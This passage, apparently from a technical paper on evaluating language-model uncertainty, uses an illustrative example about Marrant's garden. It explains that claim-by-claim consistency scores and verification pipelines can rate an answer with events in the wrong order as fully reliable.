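
Uncertainty scores for single claims have the same limitation. Suppose ten sampled accounts of Marrant's garden put the four events in the right order, but the answer being tested puts them in the wrong order. All ten samples support each of the four claims, so a consistency score would rate every claim as reliable. A claim-by-claim pipeline would also label every claim correct, so the test would count the false story as a success for the uncertainty score.
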